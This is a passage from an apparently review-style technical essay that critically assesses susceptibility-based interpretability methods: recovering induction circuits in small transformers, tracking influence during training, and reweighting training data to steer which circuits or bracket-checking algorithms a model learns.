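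But this is only one component's contribution, and the total can have a different sign. If the first component adds 1 to every head's response to the token, the totals become 0.39 and 1.20, both positive. Something similar happens in the patent dataset. Baker and colleagues found that, compared with the distribution on all tokens, susceptibilities on induction tokens were shifted in the positive direction for the layer 1 multigram heads and, to a lesser extent, for induction head 1:6.

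Head 1:6 expresses induction patterns only in comparison with its neighbours. Judged by its raw susceptibilities in the patent data, it would seem to help less with induction tokens than with the average token, which contradicts what we know about it from attention and ablation. The circuit is visible in the differences between heads, so a researcher who examined one head at a time could easily miss it or get a head's role backwards.

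### The sixteen-head analysis and the brackets

In an earlier version of the paper, Baker and colleagues analysed all sixteen heads in one matrix. The second component again separated the six multigram heads of layer 1 from the two induction heads. All the layer 0 heads were on the same side as the induction heads, and 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 had the largest loadings among them. The same five heads therefore stood out in both analyses. The three in layer 0 differed from the rest of their layer in the size of their loadings in the sixteen-head analysis, and in the sign of their loadings in the per-layer analysis.

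The third component of the sixteen-head analysis contrasted the two induction heads. Head 1:6 expressed induction patterns involving formatting tokens and opening brackets, while 1:7 expressed less syntactic ones. GitHub code contributed most at one end of the component and Wikipedia at the other. This contrast agrees with the earlier description of 1:6 as an induction head specialised to code, and is finer than the distinction between induction and multigram heads.

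The match with the bracket-matching heads is weaker. In the sixteen-head analysis, closing brackets dominated one end of the fourth component. Baker and colleagues inferred from its loadings that heads 1:4 and 1:5 express closing brackets and that 1:6 and 1:7 suppress them. Ablation had already linked 1:5, but not 1:4, to brackets. They do not name head 1:3, which has a bracket-matching label.

This could mean the susceptibilities are wrong about 1:4, or that the earlier study missed part of what 1:4 does. We can't tell which from the labels, because ablation strongly supports only the label for 1:5.

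### Four trained models and the odds of a lucky match

Baker and colleagues repeated the per-layer analysis on the three models trained from other random seeds. They report that the signs of the second component match the induction circuit in all four models. The table lists the heads in each model's circuit and the number of ways to choose that many heads from a layer of eight.

| Model | Layer 0 heads | Possible choices | Layer 1 heads | Possible choices |
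|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5 | 56 | 1:6, 1:7 | 28 |
| Second | 0:1, 0:6 | 28 | 1:0 | 8 |
| Third | 0:2, 0:4 | 28 | 1:6 | 8 |
| Fourth | 0:0, 0:3, 0:6 | 56 | 1:1, 1:3 | 28 |

In the first model, a random pair of layer 1 heads would be correct with probability 1/28, or about 3.6%, and a random group of three layer 0 heads with probability 1/56, or about 1.8%. If the two layers are independent, the chance that both are correct is 1 in 1,568.

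These figures take the size of the smaller group as given and assume that every head in a layer is equally likely to be in it. They also assume that only a match in the second component would have counted. If the researchers would also have accepted a match in the third, the probability of a match by chance roughly doubles, to 1/14 and 1/28.

The layer 0 figure also depends on counting head 0:5 as part of the circuit, although the evidence for that is weak. If we require only that the group of three include both previous-token heads, six of the 56 possible groups qualify, and the chance rises to 11%.

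The other models make luck much less plausible. If the layer 1 split is exact in all four, the combined probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 50,176 for that layer alone. Baker and colleagues count the current-token head as part of the circuit, so a match in all four models means that it was grouped with the previous-token heads each time, in three different positions. A peculiarity of head 0:5 is therefore unlikely to explain the grouping, though the results don't show what current-token heads contribute to copying.

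Ruling out luck still leaves other explanations. Heads differ in many ways, including how noisy their estimates are. In the second and third models the layer 1 split isolates a single head, which could happen whenever one head differs from the rest for any reason. The data side of the component gives some evidence against noise, because a head that was merely noisy would have no obvious reason to be paired with induction tokens.

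The definition of an induction pattern covers only rare pairs, so a component that responded to rare pairs in general would also have many induction tokens at one end. Rare pairs that have *not* occurred earlier in the context would be the natural control for this, but none of the six patterns isolates them.

Baker and colleagues also averaged each head's per-token susceptibilities by position in the context. The averages for heads 1:0 to 1:5 rose strongly with context length. They attribute the rise to longer contexts containing more repeated pairs, which these heads tend to suppress. Rarity alone wouldn't predict it, because a pair is just as rare at position 900 as at position 9. Other things also change along a context, so this is supporting evidence but doesn't replace the control.

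### Different token samples and the whole of training

Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first model with ten independent samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset to see how much the result depends on which tokens were sampled. They report that the loadings and pattern percentages varied little enough to support their interpretations.

The ten samples differ only in their tokens, since each head's susceptibilities all come from a single set of SGLD draws. A chance error in those draws would affect the loss on many tokens at once, so it would appear in all ten samples, and adding more tokens would not average it out. The other three models are a better check because each needed its own draws.

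Baker and colleagues present a second analysis as a robustness check on the separation between the induction heads and the layer 1 multigram heads. It uses susceptibilities to whole datasets instead of single tokens. They applied principal component analysis to the trajectories of these susceptibilities over 29 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the end of training. The first three components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance.

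The second component is far more prominent here, accounting for about three quarters of the variance left after the first, compared with 39% in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1 of the per-token analysis. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trajectories include large changes during training, while the per-token analysis uses a single checkpoint. Heads that develop at different times could therefore separate even if they responded to the same data at the end of training.

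The trajectory analysis does not depend on the choice of tokens or the six patterns, and it used larger batches and twice as many draws per chain. But both analyses share the same model, sampler and form of estimator, so a fault in any of these could affect both in the same way.

### A circuit in less than 2% of the variance

The second component accounts for 1.83% of the variance in layer 0 and only 0.39% in layer 1. A reader could reasonably object that a component this small might reflect almost anything, including noise.

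If the variance left after the first component were pure noise, equally large in all eight heads, the remaining seven components would have about equal shares, 0.67% each in layer 0 and 0.12% each in layer 1. The second component, induction, is about three times that large in both layers. The third, brackets, is close to the equal share, at 0.73% and 0.11%. By this rough measure, the induction component stands out from the remainder and the bracket component barely does, which fits the bracket component's weaker match with the labels.

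Real noise can differ between heads, and one head with unusually noisy estimates could produce a component of its own. The comparison therefore shows only that the second component is too large to come from the simplest kind of noise, which is equal across heads. Its association with induction tokens and its reappearance in other models are stronger evidence that it is real.

A small share of the variance also doesn't make a component unimportant, because principal component analysis ranks patterns by how much they vary across the sampled tokens, not by how much they matter for understanding the model. The small share is still a problem in practice. The researchers here already knew what an induction circuit would look like, but in a network with no known circuits, a researcher would have to set aside a component with 99% of the variance and decide that one with 0.39% deserved attention.

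### Could the estimator produce the shared response?

Heads with such different roles respond almost identically, perhaps partly because the published estimator uses whole-model draws. These draws contribute the product $\bar\phi^{\,c}\,\bar D^{\,\text{all}}$, where the first factor is the head's average rise in loss and the second is the token's loss gap, which is the same for every head.

If this product were the largest part of the estimate, the standardised columns would be almost identical. The first component would then have equal loadings and account for nearly all the variance, as it does here. This explanation is an inference that Baker and colleagues don't test, but several details make it plausible.

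One is the relative size of the terms. The covariance depends on how much the loss *fluctuates* around its average as the head's weights move, while the product depends on the average rise itself. When many directions in parameter space contribute to the rise, the average is much larger than the fluctuations. For a quadratic loss, the rise has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{n\beta},$$

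so the mean is $\sqrt\lambda$ times the standard deviation. For a head with a learning coefficient of 25, it is five times as large. The token's loss gap is probably also larger when the whole network moves than when one head does.

The signs also fit this explanation. Moving all 3 million weights at once probably destroys much of what the model has learned about which pieces of text belong together. After "wa" and "vel", "ength" is easy for the trained model to predict but would be hard for the damaged one. Spaces would remain fairly easy to predict because they are so common. The product would then be positive for "ength" and negative for spaces in every head, as in the first component.

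A small table in an earlier version of the paper gives some further evidence for this. Baker and colleagues listed ten occurrences of "://", the token that follows "http" in a web address, with their susceptibilities for head 0:0. The trained model predicted some of them with near certainty and gave others almost no probability, with losses from 0.01 to 12.00, but the susceptibilities all lay between 8.65 and 9.06. Such similar values would be expected if the estimates averaged over damaged models that could no longer use most of the context. The evidence is limited because the examples come from a discussion of the tokens with the highest susceptibilities, and selecting high values narrows their range.

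However, the same token can have quite different susceptibilities in different contexts. For head 0:0 on scientific papers, the word "to" has a positive susceptibility in ordinary sentences and a negative one (−2.23 in one example) when it is part of the LaTeX command for an arrow. For head 1:7 on posts from Hacker News, the slash has a positive susceptibility in web addresses and a negative one where it means "or", as in "saving/committing". The estimates clearly retain some information about context, although a damaged model's estimates might too.

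The heads may also really share a response. They all contribute to the same predictions, and a model can often predict the next piece of a word from the current piece alone, without using attention. Every head could then contribute less to predicting such tokens than to predicting the average token, which would give each head a positive susceptibility for them. Recomputing the first component with the component covariance alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

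This problem matters much less for the induction result than for the word-segmentation result. A pattern that is the same in every head can't distinguish one head from another, so it largely cancels in the second component. If the shared response comes from the estimator, the claim that the heads respond mainly to word boundaries would fail, but the claim about the circuit could still hold.

### How independent are the labels?

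The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The test was not blind, because three of the paper's five authors had helped produce the head labels.

The circuit labels for all four models predate susceptibilities, so nobody could have adjusted the labels to suit the new results. Most of the labels also leave little room for judgement, because they are based on attention scores, which follow a fixed formula.

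The greater risk lies in the analysis. The researchers chose whether to combine the layers or separate them, how many components to interpret and which token patterns to count, and they changed some of these choices between versions of the paper. Researchers who know the right answer may unintentionally favor choices that reveal it. The same five heads stand out in both versions, which is reassuring because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular arrangement of the matrix.

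The bracket component and the inclusion of head 0:5 are more vulnerable to this bias because the earlier evidence for each allowed more than one answer. *Towards Spectroscopy*, a later paper from the same research group, treats the usefulness of susceptibilities in very small language models as established, but it cites the induction result as support, so it isn't an outside replication. A simple blind test would be to give a newly trained model's response matrix to someone who hasn't seen its attention patterns and ask which heads form the circuit.

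### Little relation to ablation or to direct effects on the output

Baker and colleagues also found that, across tokens, a head's susceptibilities correlated very weakly with both the change in loss from zero-ablating that head and the trained model's loss. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information these simpler measures don't.

The unfavourable reading is that susceptibilities have little to do with what a head causes the model to predict. Ablation measures that effect directly, though crudely, and a new measure of a head's role that was unrelated to that effect would need a good explanation.

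Self-repair by later layers could explain some of the disagreement for layer 0 heads, but not for layer 1 heads, because layer 1 is the last layer in this model. Ablation also has a weakness that applies to both layers. Baker and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that removing a component puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the damage may not reflect the component's ordinary role.

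A more important reason for caution is that the comparison used the full susceptibilities, which consist almost entirely of the response shared by all heads. Imagine that the part specific to each head agreed *perfectly* with ablation, while the shared part had no relation to it. In layer 1, where all components after the first make up 0.86% of the variance, the correlation between susceptibility and ablation would be only about

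$$\sqrt{0.0086} \approx 0.09.$$

In layer 0 it would be about 0.22. A very small correlation is therefore compatible with close agreement in the part of the data where the induction circuit appears, especially in layer 1, but also with no agreement at all.

The result is more informative about the shared response, which makes up 95% to 99% of the variance. If that response were substantially related to ablation, the correlation would have been substantial too. The shared response therefore seems to have little to do with the effects of removing individual heads. This is another reason to doubt that it describes what the heads do, and it fits the suspicion that the estimator produces much of it.

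Baker and colleagues also asked whether expression and suppression, in their sense, correspond to a head's direct effects on the output. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before assigning probabilities. A head adds its output to the vector at the current position, so researchers can calculate how much that output directly raises or lowers each token's logit. Earlier studies used such effects to identify neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens. The preliminary investigation by Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these direct effects and expression or suppression.

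The lack of a relation isn't surprising for layer 0 heads, because a previous-token head works through the induction head and need not raise the logit of the copied token directly. It is harder to dismiss for layer 1 heads, which have no later layer to work through, so their direct effect on the logits is nearly their whole effect on the prediction. An induction head that copies "Art" after "Prior" should raise the logit of "Art", and if its susceptibility identifies the same behaviour, that susceptibility should be related to its direct effect on the logits.

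The shared response may also mask a relation here. Raising a token's logit does not always raise its probability, because another token's logit may rise more.

Nothing yet connects the first component to the causal role of any particular head, so the evidence supports the unfavourable reading of it. In four models, the second component separates heads that earlier researchers had distinguished by attention and ablation. A measure unrelated to what heads do would be unlikely to produce this result, so the favourable reading is better supported for this component.

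However, the second component agrees with ablation at the level of whole heads, and Baker and colleagues do not report a token-by-token comparison after removing the first component. If the remaining susceptibilities of heads 1:6 and 1:7 were most negative on the tokens whose loss rises most when those heads are ablated, the second component would be directly connected to the circuit's causal role. If there were no such relation, it would be unclear why the component picks out the right heads.

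## Do the measures follow structure as it forms, and predict what changed data will do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that have finished training. If susceptibilities respond to the induction circuit, they should also change while the circuit forms, and should even show how to alter the training data so that it forms sooner or not at all. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly at Timaeus, where Baker and colleagues developed the method.

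### Tokens mapped at four points in training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured per-token susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter transformer throughout its training. This gives each token in its context sixteen numbers, one for each head. They used a method called UMAP to map 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 datasets. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the sixteen-dimensional space, then places the points in two or three dimensions so that linked points stay close together.

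They drew maps for steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, the ends of stages that Hoogland and colleagues had found with the learning coefficient. They coloured each token by which of Baker and colleagues' eight patterns it matched. These patterns include numbers and formatting tokens.

At the end of training, the map is a long, thin shape with coloured bands. The researchers call this shape the rainbow serpent. Its length follows the first principal component, which accounts for 95.19% of the variance, and its thickness follows the second, which accounts for 2.62%. At step 900, the first component accounts for 98.81%, the shape is thinner, and the colours are mostly mixed.

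Any measure that gave a token similar values in every context would produce some banding, because five of the eight patterns (word starts, spacing, brackets, formatting and numbers) depend only on the token itself. The colours are mixed at step 900, however, so banding isn't automatic. Induction is a more informative pattern, because the same token can complete a repeat in one context and not in another.

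Measurements during training also need an extra assumption, because the theory of the learning coefficient describes the region around a minimum of the loss, and a network at step 900 is not at a minimum. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* adopts the usual proposal, which is to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as its own Bayesian model.

### When the induction circuit appears

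Earlier studies had dated the circuit's formation with other measures. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads rises gradually from about step 2,000 and faster from about step 8,500. The heads' attention scores change mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500.

The susceptibilities change over the same period. At step 9,000, the map shows no visible separation between induction tokens and the rest across the body's thickness. By step 17,500, the induction tokens form a clear band along one side, with word endings along the other. Between these two checkpoints, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. The heads' average susceptibility to induction patterns is slightly negative until about step 2,000, then rises, slowly at first and quickly from some point before step 10,000.

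The direction of that rise is odd, because a positive susceptibility is supposed to mean that a head suppresses a pattern. *Patterning* reports positive raw averages for induction patterns in every head, including the induction heads.

The extra term in the published estimator could explain this. It compares a token's loss when only one head is disturbed with its loss when the whole network is disturbed. Once the circuit has formed, the model can often still copy a repeated token with one head disturbed, but probably can't with all its weights disturbed. As the model learns to copy, the gap between the two losses would grow and raise the estimate for every head. The estimate would rise least for the induction heads, because disturbing one of them does damage copying.

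This explanation is an inference that neither paper tests. If it is right, the rising averages show when the model learns to copy but are poor evidence about which heads do the copying. The differences between heads, which the second component captures, would still be informative.

### The spacing fin

The maps also contain a structure nobody had looked for, which Wang, Baker and colleagues named the spacing fin. It is a flap of tokens that sticks out from the body. Each token in it is a space or similar character that follows other spacing characters, as in indented code. Tokens farther out have more spacing tokens before them on average, and some at the edge have hundreds.

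At step 9,000 these tokens form an island separate from the body. By step 17,500 the island has joined the body at one end, where the single spaces are, and by the end of training it has also joined near the line breaks.

UMAP can produce false clusters, especially when it links each point to too few neighbours. The researchers therefore redrew the maps with settings from 15 neighbours up to the equivalent of 8,000, and kept only the features that appeared at every setting. They also grouped spacing tokens by how many spacing tokens came before them, and averaged the original susceptibilities, rather than the map positions, in each group. The averages shift steadily as the number of preceding spacing tokens grows. All four independently trained models have a fin, but the island stage appears in only two.

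These checks make it likely that the fin reflects a real pattern in the estimates. A UMAP plot can show which tokens have similar susceptibilities and suggest where to look next. But UMAP distorts long distances and evens out differences in density, so the width of a gap or the bend of a body means little. The fin doesn't appear in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.39% of the variance, so whatever separates it lies mainly in the remaining 1.61%.

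The map also can't establish the researchers' suggestion that the model counts spaces. Nobody has identified the heads responsible or ablated them. A space that follows 600 others is at least 600 tokens into the context, and the token after it may be unusually easy to predict. Either its position or that predictability could produce a smooth ordering without any counting mechanism.

### Why influence might peak or change sign

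Bayesian influence functions should also vary during training, according to Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They imagine a posterior divided between two solutions, with probability $\pi$ on the new one and $1-\pi$ on the old. The covariance between two examples' losses then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution. The other comes from switching between them:

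$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\Delta_i)(\Delta_j),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in example $i$'s average loss from the old solution to the new one.

Suppose copying lowers the loss on two repeated tokens from 5 to 1. When the posterior is evenly split, the switching part is $0.25 \times (-4) \times (-4) = 4$, which contributes −4 to their influence, so more weight on either token strongly lowers the other's loss. When 99% of the probability is on one solution, the contribution shrinks to −0.16. Now suppose a third token's loss rises from 1 to 2 when the model starts copying. At the even split, this contributes +1 to its influence with the first token, so more weight on the first token raises the third token's loss.

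Influence can therefore peak at a transition, and it can change sign there or when the covariance within the new solution differs from that within the old one. The calculation is sound for a posterior that covers both solutions, but the estimates come from samples kept close to a single checkpoint, and those samples may never reach the second solution. Lee and colleagues say the main gap in the theory is the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

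### A network that learns animals before birds

Their toy model is a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units that maps eight living things to 15 features. The items form a hierarchy: animals and plants, then mammals and birds, then individual species. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the broadest distinction first, so the researchers know what it should be learning at each stage.

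While the network learns to tell animals from plants, the dog example helps it learn about the sparrow, and the influence is negative. When the network moves on to telling mammals from birds, the dog example hinders learning about the sparrow, and the influence becomes positive. The influence peaks when the network's internal representations of mammals and birds separate.

Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog and tracking the other losses over time. The pattern was similar. They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Both times match the extremes of the measured influence. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier.

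The researchers chose the sampler settings that correlated best with the retraining results, so part of the agreement comes from tuning. But a formula they derived for this network gives the same pattern without a sampler, and so does a classical influence function with a stabilising term added to the Hessian. The experiment is good evidence that influence changes over time, but it gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian influence function over the classical one.

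### Influence between induction tokens

For real text, Lee and colleagues used Pythia-14M, a public 14-million-parameter model with checkpoints from throughout training. They measured influence between tokens as correlations in 600 sequences of 55 tokens, and averaged it over six classes: parts of words, word endings, formatting tokens, opening brackets, closing brackets and induction patterns. They left out pairs of identical tokens, which might be correlated for trivial reasons.

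Opening and closing brackets help each other very early in training and then start to harm each other. When the brackets are separated by type, opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets later come to help each other, but round ones do not.

The influence between induction tokens starts to strengthen at about step 128, peaks near step 30,000 and then weakens. The researchers note that an earlier study of circuits in Pythia models found similar timing. However, step 128 is surprisingly early for copying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, puts the sudden formation of induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Pythia models read about 2 million tokens per step, so they have read only about 0.27 billion by step 128. Lee and colleagues' definition of an induction pattern also lacks Baker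 and colleagues' rarity condition, so some of the early change may come from common token pairs.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained another Pythia-14M from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They tested it on sequences whose second half repeats the first. The tokens are random and no two sequences share any, so the model can predict them only by detecting the repetition.

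The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and levelled off. The influence between first halves, and between first and repeated halves, stayed low. Since the repeated halves have no tokens in common, shared vocabulary can't explain the rise. The rise came just after the attention scores of the future induction heads began to increase, so in this run the influence function confirmed the transition but did not detect it earlier. Because the influence function measures the whole model, it can detect that copying has begun but can't locate the heads.

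### Extra weight at different times

If influence varies over training, giving extra weight to the same data should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues tested this in a 3-million-parameter transformer trained for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window, keeping the initial weights and data order the same across runs. The paper mentions five runs but lists six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000.

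Without extra weight, induction heads formed around step 7,000. The earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. The window at step 2,000 barely changed the timing. In the windows at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the attention score rose almost at once, and the heads formed as early as step 5,000.

In the run without extra weight, the influence between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and quickly after that, so it distinguished the harmful windows from the helpful ones. But the paper describes one run per window, with no repeats from other seeds. It doesn't compare the influence function with a simpler guide, such as the first rise in K-composition, or include a run that gives the extra weight to randomly chosen tokens.

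*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence scores to trace induction heads back to particular training samples, and finds those samples spread evenly over training. The researchers inserted influential samples from an early, middle or late period into the window where the heads emerge, and all of them worked better than random samples. Both this result and that of Lee and colleagues can hold, though they may seem to conflict, because the samples were always inserted at the same time, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the timing. Induction heads also kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the window masked, which is harder to fit with a critical window.

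### Turning a wanted response into data weights

George Wang and Daniel Murfet took the idea further in *Patterning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They choose how the model should respond and calculate which change in the data should produce that response, rather than changing the data and seeing how the model responds.

Let $d\mu$ be a list of small changes in the posterior averages, one per head, and $dh$ a list of small changes in the data weights, one per token. Leaving out constant factors, the definition of a susceptibility gives

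$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where $\chi$ is the response matrix with heads as rows and tokens as columns. There are far more tokens than heads, so many choices of $dh$ give the same response. Wang and Murfet take the smallest:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The symbol $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the part of an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

Take two heads and two tokens with

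$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

To raise the first head's average by 1 and lower the second's by 1, we add 0.5 to the first token's weight and subtract 0.5 from the second's. The first head then changes by $3(0.5) + 1(-0.5) = 1$, and the second by $1(0.5) + 3(-0.5) = -1$. To raise both heads by 1, we add only 0.25 to each token's weight. Moving the heads in opposite directions takes a larger change in the data because each head responds more weakly when the two weights change in opposite directions.

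For a large matrix, the singular value decomposition does the same, using pairs of a head pattern $u$ and a token pattern $v$, each with a strength $\sigma$. If the target is the second pattern over heads, the answer is simply

$$dh = \frac{1}{\sigma_2}\,v_2.$$

Reweighting the training tokens according to their coefficients on the second principal component should therefore strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. In the original model, the first component has 95.75% of the variance and the second has 2.24%. Each component's strength is proportional to the square root of its share, so a response along the second component needs a data change about 6.5 times as large as the same response along the first.

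### Reweighting along the second component

Wang and Murfet used the fully trained original model to measure susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models on that text, repeating it for up to about 20,000 steps. For tokens with a coefficient below −2 on the second component, mostly strong induction patterns, they multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens with a coefficient above zero kept a weight of 1, and weights changed gradually between −2 and zero. In the fourfold condition, for example, a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5.

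They trained four models for each condition. The share of variance in the table comes from one model per condition.

| Condition | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| Weight 1 (control) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| Weight 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| Weight 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

With a weight of 0, the susceptibilities for induction patterns were also about ten times smaller than in the control. With weights of 2 and 4, they rose sooner but ended only slightly higher. The second component's share did not rise with the weight, and was lower at a weight of 4 than in the control, so it can show that the circuit is missing but not how strong the circuit is.

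The intervention also had side effects. The control had the lowest loss on ordinary text and the weight-0 model had the highest, as one would expect after removing a common pattern from training. Removing the pattern changed the susceptibilities for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

The runs simplify the theory in two ways. When the formula raises the weight of induction tokens, it also lowers the weight of tokens at the positive end, mostly word endings, but the researchers did not lower the latter. They also took weights from a finished model and applied them from the first step of training. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest this is risky, because extra weight in the first 1,500 steps harmed the induction heads in their models. The fourfold models still did well, perhaps because the extra weight continued through the later, more favourable period.

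### Why an intervention tests more than a correlation

The reweighting runs make it less likely that the second component matched the circuit because both depend on something else, such as how rare a token pair is, or because of a fault in the sampling. If the selected tokens had nothing to do with the circuit, induction heads should still have formed when training ignored only those tokens' loss. The outcome is an attention score, which doesn't involve the posterior, so a fault in the sampler can't have produced it.

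Changing the training data tests what makes an induction head form. Ablation can't test this because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing the head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint.

Wang and Murfet also give an example that counts against rarity being the whole explanation. They coloured each token in a biomedical abstract by its coefficient on the second component. The most negative stretches were rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance onwards. A component that tracked rarity alone would have marked the first appearance too. This is a single passage, so it doesn't replace a proper control.

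### Is it only frequency?

Multiplying a token's loss by four has much the same effect as training the model on that prediction four times as often, so a sceptic could say the experiment only confirms that models learn to copy when they get more practice at copying.

There is good evidence that how often patterns appear in training data affects what a model learns. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the statistics of natural and synthetic training data. How often token pairs repeat, and how reliably the second token follows the first, strongly affected whether induction heads formed. They could draw an approximate boundary between the combinations of these two properties that produce induction heads and those that don't. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed copying in much larger models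 (1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters) by masking the loss so that copying could never predict the right token, and neither study needed susceptibilities to get its results.

The success of the reweighting is therefore unsurprising, given that the selected tokens are induction tokens. But it is evidence that the second component is a good way to select them without a definition of induction. Such a method would be valuable in a network whose circuits nobody knows, although here the researchers already knew which component to use.

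The experiment also lacks the comparisons that would show how much the susceptibilities contribute. Wang and Murfet report no run that gives the same total weight to random tokens or to tokens chosen by the simple *uvUuv* rule. The comparison with the rule matters more, because applying the rule takes almost no compute. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. If the rule did equally well, susceptibilities would still have found the right data, but they would have no practical advantage for this circuit.

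### One fin removed and another grown

Wang and Murfet also edited the training text by hand to change the fins. To remove the spacing fin, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, or with a single line break if the run ended in line breaks. After they retrained the model on the edited text, tokens from long runs of spaces in the original text were smeared towards one end of the map instead of forming an orderly fin. The model's loss was slightly higher on the original text but almost unchanged on the edited text, so the damage seems mostly confined to runs of spaces.

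To grow a new fin, the researchers gave each closing curly bracket a 50% chance of being replaced by a run of 1 to 50 of them. This made the brackets about 13 times as common on average. The retrained model's map had a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets, and the model's loss on the original text was nearly the same as before.

The removal is the fairer comparison, because the researchers measured the original and retrained models on the same text. However, they measured the new fin on the edited text, which contains long runs of brackets that the original text mostly lacks. Part of the fin may come from those extra tokens rather than from anything the model learned. Mapping the *original* model on the edited text would show whether it does.

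These experiments show that the estimates change with a model's training data, as the inversion requires. They don't test the inversion itself, because nobody used susceptibilities to choose either edit.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The frequency objection is weaker for the last experiment. Wang and Murfet used a task from Li and colleagues in which a small transformer reads up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they nest correctly, as "(())" does and "())(" does not.

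The training set leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them incorrectly. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Its score on the omitted strings shows which method it learned. A model that checks the nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

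Two solutions with the same loss can have different learning coefficients, and the posterior prefers the lower one. If $\lambda_C$ belongs to counting and $\lambda_N$ to nesting, the odds in favour of nesting are roughly

$$n^{\lambda_C - \lambda_N}$$

for $n$ training examples. With the 200,000 examples used here, a coefficient lower by 0.1 makes a solution about 3.4 times as probable. To favour one algorithm, one should therefore add examples that raise the other's coefficient.

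Wang and Murfet measured whole-model susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. They compared the three models closest to nesting with the three closest to counting, and looked for strings with the largest difference. Two kinds stood out among the incorrect strings:

- **Almost nested:** a correct string with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". These should raise the coefficient of nesting.
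- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two and which spends more of its length with closing brackets ahead, such as "))((((". These should raise the coefficient of counting.

They generated many more strings of each kind, replaced other incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten random seeds and ten data orders.

| Training data | Mean score on the omitted strings |
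|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count, a large effect in the predicted direction. With more almost-equal strings, the models shifted towards nesting, as predicted, but less strongly. The difference from the original would be more than 2.5 standard errors if the 100 models were independent, but they share seeds and data orders, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

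Both algorithms give the same answer on every added string, so neither gains accuracy from the change. Simple repetition of the desired behaviour could explain the induction result, but not this one. Frequency may still matter, because the added strings may make one algorithm easier to learn. The changes were also very large. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5% of randomly generated strings, but the researchers replaced more than a third of all the incorrect examples with them. The only comparison is with the original data, so we don't know whether hard strings chosen by a simpler method would have done as well.

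### Two steps in the prediction

For the prediction to hold, the susceptibilities must correctly predict how new data will change the learning coefficients, and training must then favour the solution with the lower coefficient.

Wang and Murfet checked the first step by estimating the coefficients of 15 existing models on each dataset. As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the coefficient of the nesting models substantially and barely changed that of the counting models. The almost-equal strings were predicted to raise the coefficient of the counting models, but the coefficients fell in all the models, and most in the nesting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

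The first step succeeded for one dataset and failed for the other. The second step succeeded for both, since the algorithm whose coefficient fell relative to the other's became more common each time. Getting both directions right is encouraging, but random guessing would do so a quarter of the time.

Training on the original data also produced different outcomes depending on the random seed and the data order. If the posterior alone determined which solution training reached, the two coefficients would have to be almost equal to produce this mixture, because even a difference of 1 would make the odds 200,000 to 1. Another factor probably affects the outcome, such as which algorithm is quicker to learn from a given starting point.

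*Patterning* describes the match between ordinary training and the posterior as a hypothesis, partly supported by earlier work by Mingard and colleagues. *Patterning in Practice* has since applied the method to reward models, but a direct test of the hypothesis would be easier in the bracket task. Researchers could build many datasets with different gaps between the two coefficients, use each gap to predict the proportion of models that should learn nesting, and compare that with the proportion that do.

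## Do susceptibilities recover more than the learning coefficient does?

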